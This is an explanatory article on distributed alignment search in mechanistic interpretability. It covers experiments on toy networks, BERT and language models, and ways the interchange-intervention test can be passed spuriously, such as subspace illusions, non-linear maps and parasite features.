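The DAS figures are the best across several settings, with three runs of each, and were measured on the same pairs used to train the rotation. The brute-force search is a weak baseline because it tried only blocks of adjacent neurons, and the 0.73 in the last column shows that it missed at least one better assignment. Even so, the gap between 0.73 and 1.00 is large, and the low score for the first object's identity shows that DAS couldn't fit just any algorithm to this network.

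The second experiment used BERT, fine-tuned on pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" and the same sentence with "car". The proposed algorithm has one variable for whether the first word entails the second and another for whether the sentence contains a negation, which reverses the answer. DAS found a perfect match in the ninth layer, with 256 rotated coordinates for each variable. (The paper prints the same nine brute-force scores for BERT as for the same/different network, so one of the two sets is probably a copying error.)

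Geiger and colleagues then kept the first rotation fixed and trained a second one within the 256 coordinates of the "entailment" variable, to test whether half of them held the identity of a single word. IIA was as high as 0.98. The supposed entailment variable was two word identities stored side by side. Swapping both words also swaps the relation between them, so a site like this can pass the original test perfectly even if the network computes entailment only in later layers. The same check on the same/different network gave an IIA of about 0.51, so that network seems to have computed whether the first pair matches and discarded the identities of the objects.

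Geiger and colleagues also ran DAS on untrained networks, which perform the same/different task at chance. DAS couldn't raise IIA at all with small hidden layers, but it could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-dimensional input. They take this as evidence that DAS cannot build new behaviour out of random structure, but the rise in IIA with very large hidden layers seems to weaken that conclusion.

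### From toy networks to language models

Choosing the number of coordinates by hand is awkward in a model with thousands of them per layer. In 2023 Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues addressed this with Boundless DAS, which learns the number along with the rotation. Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, give the formula. Coordinate $i$ takes part in the swap with weight

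$$m_i=\sigma\!\left(\frac{i-c_1}{\beta}\right)\sigma\!\left(\frac{c_2-i}{\beta}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is a smooth step from 0 to 1 and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are learned boundaries. The weight is near 1 between the boundaries and near 0 outside them. Training gradually shrinks $\beta$, so in the end each coordinate is either in or out. The researcher still has to choose the layer and the token position, usually by trying many.

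Wu and colleagues applied the method to Alpaca, a language model with seven billion parameters, using a task where the model decides whether a price lies between two bounds. An algorithm with two true/false variables, one for each bound, matched the model well, even when they changed the inputs and the wording of the instructions.

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that compares DAS with other methods for locating the same variables in the same models. The simplest method copies a layer's whole activation vector at one position. Masking learns which neurons to swap, without a rotation, and can also choose among the features of a sparse autoencoder. The table gives some of the IIA scores in percent, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

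| Variable | Model | DAS | Mask over neurons | Mask over autoencoder features | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the right option in a multiple-choice question | Gemma-2 2B | 77 (93) | 63 (84) | 51 (65) | 44 (77) |
| Answer to a school science question | Gemma-2 2B | 88 (94) | 82 (99) | 70 (89) | 63 (100) |
| Continent of a city | Gemma-2 2B | 75 (85) | 66 (71) | 64 (72) | 48 (62) |
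| Carry in two-digit addition | Llama-3.1 8B | 54 (65) | 47 (58) | 38 (55) | 35 (45) |
| Carry in two-digit addition | Gemma-2 2B | 31 (35) | 33 (43) | 32 (44) | 29 (35) |

DAS scored highest overall. Mueller and colleagues don't find this surprising, because DAS is the only method compared that uses the algorithm to construct its directions, and they treat its scores as a target for methods that don't. DAS's lead is smaller in the best-layer figures. On the science questions, even copying the whole vector reached 100%, presumably because the vector at that layer holds the answer and little else that matters, so a perfect score there doesn't require isolating anything. Autoencoder features did no better than plain neurons.

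Every method did badly on the carry. If the base is 17+25 and the source is 30+47, only the base has a carry, so replacing its carry with the source's should change the answer from 42 to 32. Mueller and colleagues describe the Gemma-2 results as chance level and the Llama results as faint signs of success. They suggest that the models may have no carry variable, or may encode it non-linearly.

In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) had even less success with Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model with released checkpoints from each stage of training. The study paired addition problems with opposite carries into one column, chosen so that a successful swap would change only that column's digit. Probes could read the carry from the activations, but on 64 held-out pairs, Boundless DAS produced the predicted answer for one pair (1.6%)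 at an early checkpoint and eight pairs (12.5%) at the final one. Copying whole activations at eight token positions never produced the predicted answer.

These scores are very low for a search trained on this goal, even under a strict criterion that required every digit to be right. Dalton lists several possible explanations that the experiment can't distinguish, including a non-linear or widely distributed representation, the wrong site, poor optimization and a wrong assumption about carries.

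For Llama-3.1 8B, other evidence suggests that the algorithm is the problem. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) studied how the model answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?". The model represents months in a circle, so one might expect it to add by moving around the circle. DAS found separate subspaces for the starting month and the number of months to add, with IIA above 95% just before a block of neurons in layer 18. For example, copying the starting month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" made the model answer "December". Just after that block, IIA for the starting month fell by about 80 points and a subspace for the answer appeared, which suggests that the block combines the two inputs.

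They then swapped activations in the answer subspace between tasks. Activations from "6+8=" made the model answer a months question with "February", the month that 14 wraps round to. Activations from "six months after August" made it complete a plain addition problem with 14. Swaps from months to addition gave the predicted sum in over 60% of cases (counting answers that were exactly 100 too high) and never gave a month. The model apparently adds first and then converts the sum to a month. This is stronger evidence than a high IIA alone, because Feucht and colleagues had trained each task's subspace separately, without swaps between tasks.

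The same study found that the model represents sums through repeating patterns with periods such as 2, 5, 10 and 100, and that small clusters of neurons compute the sum for each period. A mechanism like this may not need a separate carry. If so, the weak carry scores for Llama in the benchmark would correctly indicate that it doesn't use the proposed algorithm, though this doesn't tell us whether Olmo does.

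Testing a learned subspace outside the task that produced it can also reveal when two hypotheses correspond to the same subspace. Trinley and colleagues tested three accounts of how models choose a pronoun for someone such as a technician: the one the text gave the technician, the most recent one in the text, or the stereotypical one. In six models, Boundless DAS found a subspace for every account, with best scores from 0.60 to 1.00. They then froze each rotation and tested it on data designed to isolate the other accounts. In Gemma-2 9B, the rotation for the most recent pronoun scored 0.99 on its own data and 0.12 and 0.00 on the other two sets. The scores of the other two rotations tended to rise and fall together across models, so those two accounts may largely share one subspace.

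### When nobody has an algorithm to propose

In all of these studies, the researchers had to think of the algorithm first. People can do this for addition because they know how to add. In *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026) point out that this is impossible when nobody fully understands the network's task, such as protein folding, so they try to learn the high-level model from the low-level system alone.

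Their key assumption is that low-level variables influence one another only through a small number of hidden factors. If $A_{ij}=1$ means that variable $i$ directly influences variable $j$, then

$$A_{ij}=\bigvee_{k=1}^{m}\big(Q_{ik}\wedge R_{jk}\big),$$

where $Q_{ik}=1$ if variable $i$ feeds into factor $k$, and $R_{jk}=1$ if factor $k$ feeds into variable $j$ (this $R$ is a table of connections, not a rotation). In words, $i$ influences $j$ exactly when some factor links them. Saulus and colleagues prove that the model over the $m$ factors is a uniform transformation of the original system, which is a weaker relation than constructive abstraction. To recover the factors uniquely, apart from trivial relabelling, they also assume that each factor has some "anchor" variables that connect to it and to no other factor.

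The tests covered simulated systems with known answers and one network that does arithmetic, so the approach is far from ready for a large language model. The factors also come without names, so a person still has to work out what each one represents.

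## How a network can pass the test without running the algorithm

A high IIA shows that swaps can change a network's output as an algorithm predicts, but the network may compute its output differently when nobody intervenes. DAS searches for directions that make swaps succeed, and a successful swap can rely on activations that no real input produces. Researchers have found several ways this can let a wrong algorithm pass the test, and they disagree about how serious some of them are.

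### Subspace illusions

A swap along a single direction works only if the base and source differ along that direction and moving along it affects the output. Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) point out in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* that a direction can get these two properties from two unrelated parts. The *disconnected* part differs between inputs but doesn't affect the output, while the *dormant* part could affect the output but normally stays constant.

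Their smallest example has three hidden units. For an input $x$, the units are $(h_1,h_2,h_3)=(x,0,x)$ and the output is $2h_2+h_3$, which equals $x$. The input reaches the output only through $h_3$, since $h_1$ is disconnected from the output and $h_2$ is dormant. With 1 as the base input and 5 as the source, we swap the component along the direction halfway between $h_1$ and $h_2$. The two runs differ by 4 in $h_1$ and 0 in $h_2$. The swap splits this difference evenly, adding 2 to each unit, which gives (3,2,1) and an output of 5, as if the direction held the input. But if we replace both units completely with their source values, we get (5,0,1), and the output stays at 1.

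Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small, on a name-prediction task called indirect object identification. Given "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", the model should continue with "Mary". Earlier research had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and that later heads use this signal to pick the other name. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find one direction for this signal in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, and another inside the MLP of layer 8, a block of neurons that seems to play little part in the task. They then swapped the activation along each direction between sentences that differed only in the order of the names.

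| What they swapped | Loss of preference for the correct name | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

A loss above 100% means that the model tends to prefer the wrong name after the swap. The direction in the MLP had far more effect than the whole MLP, and most of that effect disappeared when the part of the direction that can't influence the output was removed. The effect of the direction in the residual stream hardly depended on such a part. When the MLP's weights were replaced with random numbers, there was still a direction with an even stronger effect, and that effect can't reflect anything the MLP had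 learned.

They found the same pattern in GPT-2 XL with 40 pairs of facts, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. Directions in the MLPs could change the model's answer, but the effect vanished when they removed each direction's disconnected part. But they fitted each direction to a single pair of facts, which makes overfitting easy.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. Geiger co-wrote both papers. They argue that good explanations can fail the same check, using the three-unit network as an example. Everyone agrees that $h_3$ is the right unit. But raising $h_3$ by 2 and lowering $h_2$ by 1 leaves the output unchanged, so the direction of $h_3$ also has a disconnected part. Without that part, the swap from 1 to 5 gives only 1.8, so the correct direction counts as an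 illusion.

The same calculation gives 2.6 for the misleading direction, so the check penalizes the correct direction more than the misleading one. Wu and colleagues add that Makelov and colleagues' code rescales the remaining part to unit length, which they expect to make the problem worse. But with rescaling, both swaps give 5, so the check accepts both directions instead of rejecting both. Either way, the check can't distinguish the two directions in this network, whereas replacing whole units can, as the output of 1 above shows.

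Wu and colleagues also dispute the evidence from GPT-2. They regard flipping 4.2% of answers as a failure to find anything, since DAS had reached about 85% in the study of Alpaca. The other measure can mislead, because a model whose probability for the correct name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025 has lost about half its preference for that name without changing its answer. Their objection seems right. The name task demonstrates the mechanism, but a researcher who relied on IIA would not have accepted the MLP direction.

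### Maps with no restrictions

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if DAS may use any invertible map instead of only rotations. They proved that any algorithm for a task then passes on any network that meets five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
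3. In every layer, some activations lead to each possible output.
4. The network is large enough to give each variable its own coordinate, in the right order, with a coordinate to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

The proof constructs the map so that each coordinate takes a different value for every input, which is possible because different inputs produce different activations. Any single coordinate then identifies the whole input and so determines the value of every variable.

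A swap combines a number from the source with numbers from the base, and no single input produces that combination. The inverse map must still turn it into activations, but the definition doesn't specify which ones. The map's designer can therefore choose activations that lead to the algorithm's answer. Assumption 3 guarantees that such activations exist, and there are enough of them that the designer never has to use the same ones twice. In effect, the map contains a lookup table with the algorithm's answer to every swap.

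Sutter and colleagues replaced the rotation in DAS with a reversible neural network to see whether gradient descent can find such maps. On the same/different task, IIA with this non-linear map was nearly perfect in every layer, whereas rotations had scored worse in the third layer than in the first. That difference had seemed to show where the network makes its comparisons. IIA with the non-linear map also exceeded 80% on an untrained network.

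They then tested Pythia language models on name prediction, with an algorithm that has one variable for whether the repeated name came first or second. IIA reached 100% on untrained models of every size they tried, from 31 to 410 million parameters. These models can't do the task, so the problem also occurs in cases the theorem doesn't cover.

Those test sentences were new, but they reused names from the maps' training data. When the test used new names, the non-linear map failed on the untrained 410-million-parameter model. On the trained version, the non-linear map still scored perfectly and a rotation did reasonably well. The map for the untrained model had apparently memorized how to handle particular names.

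The theorem also doesn't guarantee that a search will succeed. On the same/different task, the algorithm that only stores the first object stayed near 50% accuracy even with the non-linear map. The map could fit 1,000 training examples almost perfectly but reached no more than 55% accuracy on 1.28 million.

A researcher who allows only linear maps may miss variables that the network encodes in other ways, but if every map is allowed, passing the test is uninformative. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to set a limit between these extremes. During training, the largest Pythia model began to learn the task at around step 3,000. IIA with rotations roughly followed its progress, whereas IIA with the most flexible map was near 100% throughout. They find this suggestive but can't formally justify the intuition, and IIA with rotations also sometimes exceeded the model's own accuracy.

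Philosophers had met a similar problem decades earlier. Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) argued that, under a loose enough definition of implementation, an ordinary physical object implements any computation, because one can pair its successive states with the computation's. David Chalmers and others replied that the object's parts must also correspond to parts of the computation, and that the match must hold for inputs that didn't occur. The mappings in the new theorem meet these kinds of demands, since each variable has its own coordinate and every swap gives the right answer, but the match is still trivial.

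Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that such a network implements the algorithm, because the map would let someone control the network through the algorithm's variables. But they judge an explanation by whether it helps predict behaviour on new inputs, and by that standard the claim explains little. If a child solves the same/different puzzle by comparing the objects in each pair, we can predict that the child will still solve it when arrows replace faces. We would have no reason to expect this of a lookup table. Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest that linear maps may do better because such maps stay closer to how networks work, and they cite evidence that variables found with linear maps help predict a model's performance on altered versions of a task. The experiment with new names is a modest test of the same kind.

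### Parasite features

A linear map can't store a lookup table, but it can still connect features that the network keeps separate. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) begins with a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects in number. Suppose we add a neuron that records whether the subject is male or female, and connect its output to nothing, so the model behaves exactly as before. A linear map can still link this neuron to the direction that controls verb number, and swapping gender through this map then changes "is" to "are".

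The algebra shows why this is easy. If we swap one coordinate under an invertible linear map, the base activations $h_b$ become

$$h'=h_b+\langle r,\,h_s-h_b\rangle\,w,$$

where $h_s$ are the source activations, $r$ is the direction along which the swap measures the difference between source and base, and $w$ is the direction in which it moves the base. The map only has to satisfy $\langle r,w\rangle=1$. Let $d$ be a direction that separates inputs by gender, and let $s$ be a direction at right angles to it that steers verb number. We can then choose $r=d$ and $w=d+\lambda s$. The swap measures gender and pushes the verb, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the push.

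The push must be strong enough to change the verb when the genders differ, but not so strong that small differences between two male subjects change it too. Sutter and colleagues prove that a suitable $\lambda$ exists if the two groups are far enough apart along $d$ and each is compact enough.

Their result for pure rotations is weaker. A rotation forces $r$ and $w$ to be the same direction, such as the one halfway between $d$ and $s$, so it can't amplify a small difference. The trick then works only if the groups are already very far apart along $d$ compared with the normal range of values along $s$. (The printed proof uses $d-s$, which pushes the output the wrong way, but $d+s$ repairs it.)

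Sutter and colleagues used a rotation followed by a linear map on two coordinates, then swapped one of the two. In Pythia-1B, this was enough to make a subject's gender control whether the verb was singular or plural. Rotations alone had a smaller and less consistent effect. In Qwen2-1.5B, the best swap multiplied the odds of the intended verb form by about 17 with the linear map and about 8 without it. In GPT-2 medium, the figure was about 12 either way. They leave open whether rotations found parasite features in GPT-2 medium, but a link from gender to verb number is hard to explain otherwise.

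This rule is an implausible explanation, and seeing a model write "the woman is" is enough to refute it, without any swaps. The carry variable in Llama-3.1 8B is more worrying, because the model can add and the variable had been proposed in the MIB benchmark. Changing the carry should change the answer by 10, but rotations had done poorly at finding a subspace with this effect. Sutter and colleagues used the extra linear step to find a subspace in layer 20 that passed the test, but several checks suggest that the model doesn't use it to add.

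One check was to train the same kind of map to make the carry change the answer by an amount other than 10. This worked for every whole number from 1 to 9, with at least 96.6% accuracy. No sensible method of addition uses a carry to add 7, so success with 10 is weak evidence that the model has a carry variable.

They also removed the two-dimensional subspace altogether. Accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random planes left it at 99.12% on average. If the last digits are evenly distributed, 45% of sums involve a carry, so losing a carry variable that the model relied on should lower accuracy far more.

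To plot the difference, the researchers move test inputs to points across the plane formed by the map's two coordinates and colour each point by how the output changes. For a genuine feature, such as the number of the subject, the real inputs of each class lie in the region that produces that class's output. For the gender and carry maps, all the real inputs lie in a middle band where the output doesn't change. The two classes differ along one diagonal of the plane, but the output changes along the other. A swap therefore moves an input into a region where neither class normally lies.

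Makelov and colleagues had recommended searching in the residual stream, where they expected fewer illusions, but both parasite features came from there. The objection to these features is that the two directions are causally unrelated, although Sutter and colleagues admit that they have no precise definition of this for a neural network. The model may still use the separating direction elsewhere, as when it uses gender to choose between "he" and "she". It is easy to judge that gender and verb number are unrelated, but the judgment could be much harder for two related concepts. A parasitic result also doesn't rule out a real, non-linear carry variable.

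### Several algorithms for one network

A network can also pass the test for more than one algorithm. Sutter and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Méloux and colleagues that several algorithms can align with the same network, and that one algorithm can align with different parts of it. Every one of these passes may be correct. For example, two of the algorithms tested on the trained same/different network passed, but one is just a less detailed version of the other. Multiple passes matter more when the algorithms are incompatible descriptions of how the network works, because a high score for one is then no evidence against the other. Parasite features are a separate problem, since an alignment could be parasitic even if it is the only one that fits.

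### What each safeguard catches

The usual safeguards catch different errors:

| Safeguard | Subspace illusion | Unrestricted map | Parasite feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow only rotations | No | Yes | Partly |
| Test on new inputs | Not reliably | Yes, if the content is new | No |
| Repeat with untrained weights | Yes | Yes | Untested |
| Remove or replace what the search found | Yes, by swapping the whole component | No | Yes, if the model can do the task |

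Testing on new inputs can reveal memorization, which is why new names exposed the non-linear map and new sentences did not. This doesn't help when the false connection also holds for the new inputs. Makelov and colleagues measured their MLP direction on a separate test set. In another experiment on parasite features, Llama had to judge whether a short review was positive, and the map linked the verdict to whether the review was about food or entertainment. The test used nouns and adjectives absent from training, and swaps still made the intended verdict about 37 times more likely relative to the alternative.

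Running the test on an untrained model shows how much of a score the search can produce by itself. A low score there wouldn't rule out a parasite feature, because such a feature may depend on directions that the model learns in training. Testing an absurd algorithm on the trained model is a better control, as the experiment with adding 1 to 9 shows.

Ablation can't expose the map in the 2025 proof if the researcher overwrites a variable with its value from another input, because that is another swap and the map already contains the algorithm's output for it. Ablation is more useful against parasite features. However, language models sometimes compensate for missing parts, so a small drop in accuracy after ablating a subspace is strong evidence, but not proof, that the model wasn't using it.
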